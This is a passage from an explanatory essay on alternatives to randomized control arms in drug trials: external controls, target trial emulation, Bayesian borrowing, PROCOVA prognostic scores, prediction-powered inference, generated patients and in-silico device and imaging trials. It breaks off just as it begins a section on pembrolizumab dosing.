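Cerliponase alfa is the strongest example in favor of using patients from outside the trial as the comparison group. It treats CLN2 disease, a rare inherited condition in which a missing enzyme lets waste build up in the brain. Affected children develop more or less normally until about age three. Then they have seizures, lose their speech and their ability to walk, and usually die by their early teens. No earlier treatment had changed that course. The drug replaces the enzyme, and doctors infuse it into the brain's fluid every two weeks through an implanted port.

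The manufacturer, BioMarin, gave the drug to every child in its trial and used 42 untreated children from a registry as the control group. Over 96 weeks, 21 of the 42 untreated children lost two levels on a short scale of walking ability or lost the ability to walk. Of the 22 treated children in the comparison, one was counted as having declined, and that child had left the trial early. The FDA approved the drug in 2017 to slow the loss of walking ability.

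Chance could plausibly explain the trial's result only if the registry greatly overstated the treated children's risk. If they had faced the registry's 50 percent risk, the chance of seeing one decline or none among 22 would be about 1 in 180,000. If their true risk was 25 percent, the chance would still be only about 1 in 70. The risk would have to be about 20 percent, less than half the registry's figure, for a useless drug to have even a 5 percent chance of producing this result. The children in the trial may have been somewhat luckier, richer or better cared for than those in the registry, but a gap that large is hard to believe for a disease that no care had been known to slow.

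That last condition is what the ECMO babies lacked, because their survival depended on ventilator care that hospitals could improve.

Even here, the external control gave much stronger evidence that the drug works than of how well it works. After adjustment for age, starting ability and genetic mutation, treated children had 13 times the odds of avoiding a decline, with a 95 percent interval from 1.2 to 147.

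The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a revised draft from June, similarly accepts support from external controls on six conditions. The disease must have a well-defined natural course. The outside patients must closely resemble the trial's patients, and the two groups' other treatments must also be very similar. The outcome must be objective and must be defined and measured the same way in both groups, and follow-up must start at a comparable point. The estimated effect must be so large that bias is unlikely to explain all of it.

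Cancer doctors have long relied on a version of this argument. Tumors rarely shrink on their own, so a trial in which many shrink needs no control arm to show that the drug shrank them. The 2023 draft rules out diseases whose course is well understood but varies from patient to patient. That excludes most common diseases, for which most new drugs have modest effects.

### Copying a trial in health records

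For drugs like these, researchers have to design the study carefully to reduce the part they can't verify. In the leading method, target trial emulation, they write down the trial they would run if they could, including who may enter, what each group takes, when follow-up starts and what counts as an outcome. Then they apply those rules to records of ordinary care. Unlike a historical control, an emulation takes both the treatment and comparison groups from the records, so it works only for drugs that doctors already prescribe.

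Hormone therapy after menopause was the case that made people take the method seriously. In the Nurses' Health Study, which has followed more than 100,000 American nurses by questionnaire since 1976, women taking hormones had roughly 40 percent less coronary heart disease than women who never had. Many doctors prescribed hormones partly to protect the heart. The Women's Health Initiative later randomly assigned 16,608 women to estrogen plus progestin or a placebo, and stopped that trial in 2002, after about five years. In the trial's final analysis, coronary disease was 24 percent more common in the hormone group overall and 81 percent more common in the first year.

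Confounding was part of the problem, and most people blamed it, since hormone users tended to be healthier and better off. But in 2008 the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalyzed the data on the same nurses and found another error in the earlier analyses, which had compared current users with women who had never used hormones. If hormones cause heart attacks soon after a woman starts taking them, the women who have those heart attacks drop out of the group of current users, leaving those who got through the dangerous period. This error doesn't arise in a trial, because researchers count every woman from the day she is assigned to a group.

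Hernán's team therefore treated each two-yearly questionnaire as the start of a new trial. They took women who had not recently used hormones, compared those who then started with those who did not, and counted every heart attack from that point. The benefit disappeared. Starters had 42 percent more coronary disease in the first two years, with an interval from 8 percent less to 120 percent more, and 4 percent less over the whole follow-up. The team argued that the remaining gap from the trial came largely from differences in how long the women had been past menopause and how long researchers followed them.

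Much of a famous failure of observational data therefore came from a badly posed question, and the same data could give a better answer. But Hernán's team already knew the trial's result when they started. A fairer test fixes the analysis in advance and repeats the comparison across many trials.

### Thirty-two trials

The RCT-DUPLICATE project used US insurance claims to try to copy 30 completed trials and two that were still running. Wang and Schneeweiss reported the results in 2023 in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*. For each trial, the team registered a protocol before comparing any outcomes, then used propensity scores to match patients on more than 100 characteristics. The team picked trials that claims data could plausibly copy, so this was close to a best case for this method.

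The correlation between the trials' results and the emulations' was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design the team could copy closely and 0.53 for the other 16. The individual results, given below as hazard ratios, are more instructive. A hazard ratio of 0.87 means that the outcome occurred at a 13 percent lower rate on the drug.

| Trial | Randomized result | Claims before matching | Claims after matching |
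|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes drug, heart outcomes) | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| HORIZON-PFT (osteoporosis drug, fractures) | 0.59 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| SAVOR-TIMI (diabetes drug, heart outcomes) | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| IMPACT (inhaler for lung disease, flare-ups) | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

Matching helped a great deal in LEADER and HORIZON-PFT. Without it, the osteoporosis drug in HORIZON-PFT seemed to cause fractures, presumably because doctors gave it to the people most likely to have them.

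SAVOR-TIMI shows the limit of this approach. Insurance claims contain nobody on a placebo, so the team used patients on an older diabetes drug that should not affect the heart. That drug was much cheaper, and the team expected the people taking it to be poorer in ways that claims barely record. The matched comparison showed a 19 percent reduction with the new drug that the trial did not find, and its 95 percent interval, 0.76 to 0.86, was well below 1, the value for no effect. This is the same problem as in the invented example, with money instead of frailty as the difference between the groups.

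The claims-based prediction of IMPACT failed for a different reason. The trial made patients stop their usual maintenance treatment when they were randomized, which can trigger flare-ups, and ordinary care has no similar step. The claims estimate may therefore be reasonable for ordinary care even though it mispredicted the trial.

The 0.82 correlation is weaker evidence for a regulator than it looks. Removing one or two outlying trials moves it anywhere from 0.44 to 0.86, and the team sorted the trials into close and loose copies only after the fact. The spread of the errors is more useful. On average the emulations were neither too favorable nor too unfavorable, but the 95 percent range for a single pair ran from about a third too low to almost half too high. For a drug that truly cuts heart attacks by 15 percent, that range runs from a 42 percent cut to a 25 percent increase. Some of this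 spread is chance error in the trials themselves, which no emulation could reproduce.

The two trials still under way were the cleanest test, because the team had its results before the trials' results became public. Both emulations agreed with the trials on every measure, but neither trial found a clear difference between its treatments.

The team also tried to catch confounding by checking outcomes on which the drug's effect was already known. A drug that prevents blood clots should not affect pneumonia, for example, yet in one emulation the patients on it had 17 percent fewer hospital stays for pneumonia. Such checks are the best practical answer to Fisher, since they can expose a false assumption, though they cannot prove that an assumption is true. But they were not very sensitive. Of 35 checks, 29 came out as expected, including the one for SAVOR-TIMI, and five of the six failures came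 from emulations that agreed well with their trials.

Results look worse in later work on cancer drugs. *Target trial emulation in oncology* compares 21 emulations with their trials, and only nine agreed on both the size of the effect and its statistical significance. Across the cancer studies it reviews, researchers could apply only 228 of the trials' 568 entry conditions to the records. The emulations that agreed on both measures applied a median of 80 percent of the conditions, compared with 52 percent for the rest.

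Some researchers now test the method against trials before relying on it. *Cardiovascular outcomes of semaglutide and tirzepatide for patients with type 2 diabetes* uses RCT-DUPLICATE's measures of agreement to compare its emulations with two large trials. This seems the right approach, because an emulation that reproduces a known result deserves some trust on a similar question, such as the effect of the same drug in a slightly different group of patients.

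### Giving outside patients partial weight

A trial can use both randomized and outside controls by randomizing a few patients to the control arm and adding data from past patients, with each past patient counting as less than one person in the analysis. Statisticians call this borrowing, and usually do it with Bayesian methods, which combine what was known before a study (the prior) with the study's results.

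Suppose 20 of 100 past patients recovered without the drug. In the new trial, 8 of 20 controls and 20 of 40 patients on the drug recover. If we count each past patient as a fifth of a new one, the past data amount to 4 recoveries among 20 patients. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) calls these pseudo-counts. Adding them to the new controls gives 12 recoveries among 40 patients, or 30 percent.

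The typical error in the table is the expected error in the estimated recovery rate without the drug, if the true rate today is 40 percent.

| Weight of each past patient | Estimated recovery without the drug | Apparent benefit of the drug | Typical error if the past rate was also 40% | Typical error if the past rate was 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 10 points | 11 points | 11 points |
| 0.2 | 30% | 20 points | 6 points | 12 points |
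| 1 | 23% | 27 points | 4 points | 17 points |

If nothing has changed since the outside patients were treated, giving them a weight of one fifth nearly halves the error. If care has improved as much as it may have for the Boston babies, including them at that weight makes the estimate slightly less accurate and doubles the drug's apparent benefit. The choice of weight reflects a guess about how comparable the outside patients are, and it limits the error if that guess is wrong.

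A fixed weight does not change with the new controls' results. Other methods lower the weight when past and present results disagree, but they need enough present patients to detect the difference. Detecting it is hardest in small trials, which have the most to gain from borrowing. If the true recovery rate had risen from 20 percent to 30, we would expect 6 recoveries among 20 controls instead of 4, but the old rate would produce 6 or more about one time in five by chance.

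### What regulators accept

Sponsors normally design a trial so that a useless drug has at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing. Borrowing data from past patients can push the chance above that limit, as the table shows, because a useless drug looks good when compared with patients from a period when outcomes were worse. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) lets a sponsor agree with the agency on a different criterion, such as a high enough probability that the benefit exceeds some minimum. The sponsor must then fix the prior in advance, justify it, and simulate what happens if the past data are misleading.

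The agency also prefers borrowing a randomized comparison from an earlier trial to borrowing past controls alone, which requires more assumptions, and less plausible ones. Its main example of a success is Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections that it approved in 2022. The company borrowed the comparison between treatment and placebo from its own earlier randomized trial.

FDA's guidance on externally controlled trials is still the draft of February 2023. The June 2026 document refers to it as a draft, and FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* shows no final version as of October 20, 2026. According to Citeline's *US FDA External Controls Guidance Does Little To Advance The Cause*, companies and patient groups attacked the draft's skeptical tone when it appeared, and some said it ignored the particular problems of rare diseases.

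In its final guideline, Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, prefers randomized trials where they are feasible and judges external controls case by case. The draft covered only real patients. Baker McKenzie's *External control arms based on real world data MHRA consultation opens* (2025) noted that it excluded virtual control arms with simulated patient data.

The patient groups are right that a randomized trial for a rare disease may take many years to fill, but a shortage of patients doesn't make outside patients more comparable. In its 2023 draft guidance, the FDA tells sponsors to choose another design when an external control is unlikely to be convincing, however rare the disease. Cerliponase alfa was approved with an external control because its effect was enormous. A drug for an equally rare disease that slowed the decline by a fifth would need randomized controls, perhaps supplemented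 with outside patients.

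## Using predictions to make a randomized trial smaller

Data from past patients can also reduce the size of a trial that keeps its randomized control arm. A trial needs many patients mainly because patients in the same arm fare differently, and these differences have to average out. If a model trained on past patients can predict some of the differences, a statistician can subtract the predicted part, and a smaller trial will give an equally precise answer.

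The best-known version is prognostic covariate adjustment, or PROCOVA, from Charles Fisher's company Unlearn.AI. It has four steps:

1. Train a model on patients who got the control treatment in earlier studies, so that it predicts a patient's outcome from measurements taken at the start. Then freeze the model.
2. Run the model on everyone who joins the new trial, using only measurements from before randomization. Each participant's predicted outcome on placebo is their prognostic score.
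3. Randomize the participants and follow both arms as usual.
4. Estimate the treatment effect with a regression that includes the score:

Y = β₀ + τT + β₁S + ε

Y is a participant's real outcome, T is 1 for people on the drug and 0 for controls, τ is the treatment effect, S is the score, and ε is the variation that the other terms don't explain. The regression estimates β₁, the weight on the score, from the new trial's data.

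### Why a bad model does not bias the result

The four invented patients from the first section would have 2, 4, 10 and 12 sick days without the drug, and one fewer each with it. Suppose a model predicts 8, 8, 16 and 16 days. It correctly predicts more sick days for the sicker pair, but its predictions are five days too high on average. A second model ranks the patients in reverse order, predicting 12, 10, 4 and 2 days. The table shows the drug's apparent effect if a researcher subtracts each patient's prediction from their outcome before comparing the groups.

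| Who gets the drug | No predictions | Model that overshoots | Backwards model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | −9 | −1 | −17 |
| A, C | −3 | −3 | −5 |
| A, D | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B, C | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B, D | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| C, D | +7 | −1 | +15 |
| Average | −1 | −1 | −1 |

All three columns average −1, the true effect. The model made its predictions before the draw, so which group has the higher predictions depends only on chance, and the difference between the groups' predictions averages zero over all the draws. Subtracting that difference changes the spread of the results but not their average. The five-day overshoot cancels out because it affects both groups equally.

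The backwards model doubles the scatter because the table subtracts its predictions with a weight of 1. PROCOVA's regression would instead give a useless score a weight near zero and a backwards score a negative weight, so in a large trial with equal arms, using a bad score would be about as good as using none.

Suppose all four patients get the drug and the first model's predictions replace the control arm. The patients average 6 sick days and the model predicts 12, so the drug appears to prevent 6 sick days instead of 1. All of the model's error goes into the estimate, and researchers cannot detect it from the trial's data without a control arm, as Yang (2026) explains in *Digital Twins for Clinical Development*. PROCOVA keeps the control arm, so Fisher's objection that outside controls depend on unverifiable knowledge doesn't apply to it.

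The guarantee holds only if the score uses only measurements from before randomization and the company fixes the score in advance. Without the second condition, the company could build twenty models and report the one that makes its drug look best. In small trials the regression can also introduce a bias, but it is usually negligible.

The model is estimated from a limited number of past patients, and the confidence interval doesn't account for the uncertainty in that estimate. In many two-stage methods, this omission makes the interval too narrow. Seya and Taguri (2026), in *On the uncertainty from the first-stage estimation of prognostic covariate adjustment*, proved that it makes no difference here in large trials, because the treatment effect is the same whichever score the regression uses. They recommend a more cautious formula if there are few past patients.

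### How many participants a prediction saves

If r is the correlation between the score and the outcome, the score accounts for a share r² of the variation in outcomes among patients. The uncertainty in the treatment effect depends on the remaining variation divided by the number of patients. So a trial that would need N patients without adjusting for the score needs about N × (1 − r²) with the adjustment.

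The table below shows the savings for a trial of 1,000 people. The last two columns compare the score with ordinary adjustment for a single baseline measurement, such as blood pressure on the first day of a blood pressure trial.

| Correlation of the score with the outcome | Participants needed | Saved, compared with no adjustment | Saved, if the baseline measurement alone has a correlation of 0.3 | Saved, if it alone has a correlation of 0.5 |
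|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 910 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 750 | 250 | 160 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 510 | 490 | 400 | 240 |

The last two columns are the fairer test, because statisticians have adjusted for baseline measurements without AI since the 1930s. Halving a trial requires a correlation of about 0.71 between the predicted and actual results. A score with a correlation of 0.5 makes the trial no smaller than adjusting for the first day's blood pressure would, if that predicts the result equally well.

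Unlearn simulated this comparison for the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Union's drug regulator. For each situation, it generated 10,000 trials of 500 patients with a known treatment effect. The figures are average squared errors, so lower is better, and come from EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022).

| Simulated situation | No adjustment | Ordinary baseline adjustment | Score only | Both |
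|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rises in a straight line with the baseline measurements | 3.49 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Relationship is curved | 7.73 | 5.11 | 1.85 | 1.82 |
| Drug helps some patients more than others | 5.54 | 2.98 | 2.32 | 2.19 |
| Past patients differ from the trial's patients | 7.65 | 5.00 | 6.79 | 4.86 |

The score does far better than ordinary adjustment where the relationship is curved, because a machine-learning model can learn a curve and ordinary adjustment fits a straight line. It adds nothing in the first row. In the last row it does worse than ordinary adjustment, because its weights come from past patients while ordinary adjustment fits its weights to the trial's own patients, but it still does better than no adjustment.

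### What the regulators accepted

In September 2022 EMA qualified PROCOVA, which means that it accepted in advance the method's use in phase 2 and 3 randomized trials with continuous outcomes, such as a change in a test score. A company may use PROCOVA for its main analysis. It may also enroll fewer people because of the prognostic score, if the sample size calculation allows for the score predicting less accurately than expected and the trial stays large enough for other purposes, such as detecting side effects.

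EMA declined to qualify a general method for building the model. It also declined to make general statements about how precise such models are or whether they would meaningfully shrink trials in every disease. Each company has to show that its own model works on data the model has not seen and that it should outperform ordinary adjustment. The application did not cover yes-or-no outcomes or survival times, for which adjusting for a score can change the meaning of the estimated effect as well as its precision.

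In EMA's *Submission of comments on Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™) with responses* (2022), the drug company MSD called it unrealistic to expect extra precision from a machine-learning score once a trial has adjusted for the baseline measurement and other known factors. A committee of the International Society for Clinical Biostatistics complained that the draft opinion read like marketing. EMA added a statement that it was not singling out any method as the best.

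The FDA took a similar position. *US FDA comments on Unlearn's PROCOVA methodology* (Fisher, 2024) reproduces the agency's reply to Unlearn, which had applied to a pilot program for new drug development tools. The FDA turned the application down because its existing guidance already covered the method, and added that PROCOVA "may or may not" give a more precise estimate than traditional adjustment. So both regulators were comfortable with PROCOVA because it is a standard regression with an unusually complex covariate.

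### Savings so far

Most published reductions in trial size come from re-analyses of finished trials, mainly in Alzheimer's disease. In a submission to EMA, Unlearn re-analyzed a trial of DHA, an omega-3 fatty acid, with 402 participants. The predictions of its two models had correlations of 0.36 and 0.43 with the outcomes of past patients kept out of the training data. After reducing these correlations by a tenth, Unlearn calculated that 361 or 343 participants would have been enough, depending on the model. Unlearn also called correlations of 0.5 to 0.8 "quite realistic" in the submission, but neither model reached 0.5. EMA objected that the re-analysis left out patients who had dropped out, and said it would not accept this in a real application.

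The drug company AbbVie and Unlearn got similar results from AWARE, a trial of tilavonemab in 453 people with early Alzheimer's. The model was trained on data from 6,736 people in earlier studies, according to *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025). *Assessment of AI-generated digital twin (DT) methodology* (Wang, Florian and colleagues, 2025) found correlations of 0.36 and 0.31 on the trial's two main scales and estimated that the score could have cut the sample by 5 to 10 percent.

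Unlearn has also reported larger reductions. It told NeurologyLive that its twins could have cut the AWARE sample by up to 15 percent and the control arm by up to 26 percent. These two figures describe the same gain. In a trial with 500 people in each arm, a 15 percent cut leaves 425 in each, and a trial with 500 on the drug and 370 controls is equally precise. Similarly, the 33 percent cut in controls that Unlearn reported for three Johnson & Johnson trials is equivalent to making the whole trial about 20 percent smaller. Taking the whole cut from the control arm does mean that fewer people get the placebo, which matters to anyone who thinks placebo patients are worse off.

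A trial that enrolls fewer people because of such a score could lose power if the score predicts poorly. Smith, Fakhouri and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes*, start with a hypothetical phase 3 Alzheimer's trial with 1,000 participants and 90 percent power, meaning a 90 percent chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size. They would reduce enrollment to 900, because in AWARE the score had removed about 16 percent of the variance at 18 months on a scale of memory and daily functioning. If the score did not predict outcomes at all, the power would still be above 86 percent.

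However, the trial would also have to succeed on a second scale, a test of cognition, and there the score removed only 4.5 percent of the variance at 18 months. On that scale, 900 participants with the score would give about as much precision as 942 without it, and the power would be about 88 percent. That loss of power is small, but the proposed cut in participants is based on the better of the two results. In three other trials, the reductions ranged from 2 percent to 31 percent, and the highest came from a group of 46 patients.

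Smith and colleagues, most of whom work for Unlearn, describe lost power as a risk to the company running the trial. Participants share that risk, because they face the trial's dangers for nothing if it is too small to give an answer. The company can limit the risk by checking the score's predictions partway through the trial, without revealing who got the drug, and enrolling more people if the predictions are poor.

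Alzheimer's also suits the method unusually well. Unlearn chose it partly because researchers had run more than 150 randomized trials since the 1990s, and because standard care had barely changed in 17 years. Baseline measurements predict little in these trials, so ordinary adjustment for them adds little precision. Now that doctors can prescribe drugs that clear amyloid, future control patients may decline differently from past ones. In a randomized trial, that would make the score less useful but would not bias the result.

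Making a trial smaller may not require a sophisticated model. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*, a review of work on dementia, reports that an independent method that finds similar past patients reduced the number of participants needed by about as much as the companies' generative models did. In *A digital twin technique using external observational data to reduce sample sizes*, Andrews and Collins (2025) likewise increased a simulated trial's power by matching each participant with people from an older study.

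In October 2026 the German drug company Boehringer Ingelheim and Microsoft announced a project on digital twins, starting with lung health. It will explore control arms made up partly or wholly of existing patient data (Robinson, *Boehringer & Microsoft*, 2026). This goes well beyond PROCOVA and brings back the problem of comparability. The project is a feasibility study with no reported savings (Move the Needle, *Boehringer Ingelheim and Microsoft explore digital patient twins for drug trials*, 2026). Boehringer's chief medical officer, Lykke Hinsch Gylvin, told McKinsey that several of the company's studies already use digital twins to keep placebo arms small, but she gave no figures.

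### Prediction-powered inference

Sometimes researchers have predictions for a great many people and real outcomes for only a few. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues published in 2023, combines the two. It averages all the predictions, then subtracts the average error among the people with real outcomes:

estimate = average prediction for everyone − average of (prediction − outcome) for the people measured

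Suppose a hospital group wants to know its patients' average symptom score after a year of usual care. A model's predicted scores for 10,000 patients average 12. Researchers also follow 200 other patients, chosen at random. The model predicted an average of 12.5 for these 200, but their real average was 10. Since the predictions were 2.5 too high on average, the researchers subtract 2.5 from 12 and estimate 9.5.

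If the scores have a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.7 with the predictions, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.51. The 200 measured patients alone would give 0.71, so adding the predictions improves precision about as much as measuring 185 more patients. A million more predictions would hardly reduce the standard error further, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about the size of the model's error, which only more measured patients can reduce. Someone who treated the 10,000 predictions as measured scores would report an average of 12, which is about two and a half points too high, and would be very confident in it because the standard error would be only 0.07.

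The correction works only if the measured patients represent the rest. If the 200 had been volunteers, the model's error among them might differ from its error among everyone else. Using a poor model's predictions can also make the estimate less precise than ignoring them, so later versions of the method give poor predictions less weight, much as PROCOVA's regression does.

*A digital twin methodology using real patient data for sample size reduction* applies this approach to Alzheimer's trials, using predictions based on similar people in an older database. The method can shrink the control arm, but measuring a new drug's effect still requires real patients taking the drug and some real controls, who are needed to measure the model's error.

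### Generated patients counted as real ones

A company could instead train a model on a trial's patients, generate new records and add them to the trial as if they were more patients. These records have no real outcomes to check against, unlike the digital twins in PROCOVA. The MRCT Center (2026), a Harvard-affiliated group that studies clinical trials, points out that researchers can compare a twin's predictions with what happened to the real participant.

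If 100 patients have outcomes with a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of their average is 10/√100, or 1. If a generator trained on those patients produces 1,000 artificial ones, the usual formula gives a standard error of 10/√1,000, or 0.32. This threefold drop is misleading because the artificial patients add no new information about the disease. Copying each real patient's file ten times would shrink the standard error just as much. If the original 100 happened to be healthier than most patients, the artificial ones will be too.

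This false precision can get a useless drug approved. If a company enlarged both arms of its trial tenfold in this way, using a generator that reproduced each arm's average perfectly, a useless drug would pass about 28 percent of the time instead of the usual 2.5 percent. A worse generator would add further errors.

In 2024 Khaled El Emam and colleagues, who build data generators, tested generated data on three real health datasets. When they analyzed a single generated dataset as if it were real, the confidence intervals were wrong, and enlarging the dataset inflated its statistical power. The intervals were right when they generated at least ten datasets of the original size and combined the results with formulas that account for the differences between them. Enlarging the datasets then brought only a marginal benefit, as it should.

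El Emam's group still defends using generated patients in trials that cannot recruit enough people. In a 2025 study, it removed the patients who had joined last from nine datasets from finished breast cancer trials, trained generators on the rest and generated replacements. With up to 40 percent of the patients missing, the best generator mostly reproduced the published conclusions. The group argues that this is better than drawing conclusions from an underpowered trial, and that outside controls are no substitute because poor recruitment leaves every arm short of patients.

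The problem is real, but agreement with the finished trials is weak evidence for the solution, because the first 60 percent of a trial's patients largely determine its final result. Counting the generated 40 percent of patients as real would also raise a useless drug's chance of passing from 2.5 percent to about 9 percent. The combining formulas would prevent this, but the confidence interval would then be about as wide as with the real patients alone, so an underpowered trial would remain underpowered.

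A better defence of generated data comes from blood cancer research. In 2023 Saverio D'Amico and colleagues used data from 944 patients with myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of bone marrow disorders, to generate a much larger cohort. From it they derived a molecular classification like the one researchers had worked out from a later group of more than 2,000 real patients. Generated records may make a pattern easier to find, but the pattern must have come from the 944 patients or from the generator's assumptions, and only the later real patients could show that it held more widely.

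A generator trained on patients from outside the trial adds new information, but it has the same problems as external controls. Its records should therefore get the same reduced weight as any other data borrowed from outside the trial.

Yang thinks fully generated patients are most useful for planning trials. A company can simulate a trial many times under different entry rules, sample sizes and drop-out rates before enrolling anyone. Errors compound when a model generates both the patients and their outcomes, so a company should check the generator against real data before relying on the plan. If the plan is still wrong, the randomized trial that follows can reveal the error.

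## Computed bodies in place of patients

External controls and prognostic scores both come from patients who have already had the disease. They can help estimate how someone would fare without a new drug, but not with it. An in-silico trial tries to compute both outcomes for virtual patients.

A statistical forecast fits a pattern to patients' outcomes and relies on that pattern continuing. A mechanistic model starts from physics or physiology, such as the equations for how blood moves through an artery. An engineer can change a device's shape in the model and get a new result, even if no patient has ever had that device. Balmus, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, call the two approaches top-down and bottom-up, and note that researchers combine them more often than they choose between them. Many in-silico trials therefore include a rule fitted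 to data, often at the last step, where it predicts the patient's health from the simulated body.

### Building a virtual trial

A brain aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst. Doctors can treat some aneurysms with a flow diverter, a fine mesh tube that they place in the artery across the neck of the bulge. Less blood then enters the bulge, the blood inside clots, and over some months the bulge seals off. Sarrami-Foroushani, Lassila and colleagues (2021), in *In-silico trial of intracranial flow diverters replicates and expands insights*, simulated a trial of one such device, Medtronic's Pipeline, and called it FD-PASS. They built it in four steps:

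1. They took 3D models of real aneurysms from a European research project and kept the 82 that met entry rules like those of the human trials and were sharp enough to compute on.
2. They added blood flow. A model trained on MRI measurements of 17 healthy young adults supplied the pulse, which the team scaled to each artery. They then repeated this with high blood pressure, which turned 82 anatomies into 164 virtual patients.
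3. They placed a virtual Pipeline, with 48 wires each 30 micrometers thick, across the neck of every aneurysm, and solved the equations of fluid flow for three heartbeats.
4. They counted the treatment as a success if the device slowed the blood in the aneurysm by more than 35 percent on average.

The first three steps are mostly geometry and physics. The last is a surrogate from an earlier study of 12 patients. The team needed it because nobody understands the body's long-term response well enough to compute whether an aneurysm will have sealed a year later.

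The team compared the result with three human trials of the same device. About half the patients in those trials had high blood pressure, so the fair comparison is with all 164 virtual patients.

| Trial | Aneurysms | Average size | Share sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD-PASS (virtual) | 164 | 9.1 mm | 75% (83% with normal blood pressure, 67% with high) |
| PREMIER | 141 | 5.0 mm | 77% at one year |
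| ASPIRe | 207 | 14.5 mm | 75% at about eight months |
| PUFS | 109 | 18.2 mm | 74% at six months, 87% at one year, 95% at five years |

The aneurysms behind these seemingly well-matched results were of very different sizes. PUFS enrolled only patients with aneurysms wider than 10 mm. The model predicted success in 62 percent of its virtual patients with aneurysms that large, well below the 87 percent seen in PUFS at one year. Doctors in PUFS used more than one device in 98 percent of patients, while each virtual patient got only one, which may explain some of the gap. The model also gives a single success rate that isn't tied to any point in time, while the rate in PUFS rose by 21 percentage points between six months and five years, so whether the model "replicated" the trial depends on which follow-up date is used for the comparison.

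The main outcome of FD-PASS was whether the device worked. It didn't include strokes or bleeding, so the trial didn't measure safety. The team did simulate clotting in four virtual patients. In one with high blood pressure, a clot formed in a neighboring artery, which could explain why a registry of real patients had linked high blood pressure to strokes after this treatment. That is a useful hypothesis, but four simulations can't show how often such clots form.

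### Simulated mammograms

FDA scientists ran a more demanding test. A standard digital mammogram is a flat x-ray image, while tomosynthesis takes x-rays from many angles and reconstructs the breast in slices. Siemens had sought approval for tomosynthesis as a replacement by submitting a trial in which 31 radiologists read images of 326 women. The trial took about four years, and every woman received radiation from both methods.

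Badano, Graff and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography*, repeated the comparison without any women, in a simulated trial called VICTRE. They generated 2,986 virtual breasts of varying size and density, inserted lesions into about two-thirds of them, and traced simulated x-rays through each one. Thirty computer readers judged the images. The team adjusted the lesions until the flat mammograms performed about as well as published ones, but did not look at the tomosynthesis results until it had finalized the models.

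The outcome was the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen image with cancer as more suspicious than one without, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect reader would score 1.

| | Radiologists and real women | Computer readers and virtual women |
|---|---|---|
| Flat mammogram | 0.818 | 0.901 |
| Tomosynthesis | 0.861 | 0.960 |
| Gain from tomosynthesis | +0.043 | +0.059 |
| Gain for masses | +0.065 | +0.090 |
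| Gain for calcifications | −0.047 | +0.027 |

The simulation overestimated the performance of both methods by more than the difference between them, but it got the difference about right because the shared error cancelled. This is why a simulation that supplies both arms of a trial can be more accurate than one that supplies only the controls.

The errors did not cancel out for calcifications, the tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer. Badano and colleagues call the results consistent because tomosynthesis gained more on masses than on calcifications in both trials. But the trials' results differ on whether it helps with calcifications at all, and a gap that wide would arise by chance only about 2 times in 100. The human trial had just 29 calcified lesions, too few to settle which method is better for them. Still, the team suggests the simulation may be wrong because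 virtual women don't move, so small specks stay sharper than they would in real images. If movement blurs tomosynthesis more, because a woman must keep still for 25 exposures, the error would affect only that arm.

The computer readers also had an easier task than radiologists. According to *In silico imaging clinical trials*, they were given the lesion's appearance and location in advance. VICTRE used one shape of mass and one kind of calcium cluster, and left out lesion types that made up 15 percent of the lesions in the human trial.

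The team estimated that VICTRE needed a third of the resources of the human trial, and concluded that it would have led to a similar regulatory decision. They wrote that the method is meant to complement and minimize human trials, not replace them. That seems right, because the simulation was a good guide for masses but on its own would have given a very precise and possibly wrong answer about calcifications.

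### A simulator in place of animal tests

The best-known regulatory success is UVA/Padova, a simulator of type 1 diabetes from the Universities of Virginia and Padova. People with this disease make little or no insulin. An "artificial pancreas" measures their glucose with a sensor, uses an algorithm to choose the insulin dose, and delivers it through a pump. In 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator in place of animal trials for testing such algorithms.

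The simulator has 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Its equations track glucose and insulin through the gut and the rest of the body, and it also simulates the errors of real sensors and pumps. It computes a day of treatment in under two seconds, so a developer can try thousands of combinations of meals and doses that no one would try on a real child.

The simulator is used to screen ideas, the least risky use of stand-in data. *Diabetes Technology* warns that good simulated performance "does not guarantee in vivo performance" and describes the simulator as a way to test extreme situations and rule out poor designs. Algorithms that pass still go to trials on people. Balmus and colleagues report that, by the developers' count, six have reached clinical practice.

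The early versions show why that order matters. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports that, until the 2017 version, the same meal produced the same glucose curve in virtual patients at breakfast, lunch and dinner. Real people's sensitivity to insulin changes during the day, and their glucose often rises around dawn. An algorithm tuned to the early virtual patients could have done well in simulation and then given real people the wrong insulin dose every morning.

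### Where modeling did replace a human trial

Patients used to get pembrolizumab, a cancer drug that Merck sells as Keytruda, by infusion every three weeks. Merck wanted to offer twice the dose every six weeks. The direct way to show that this works equally well would be to randomize patients between the schedules and compare how long they live.

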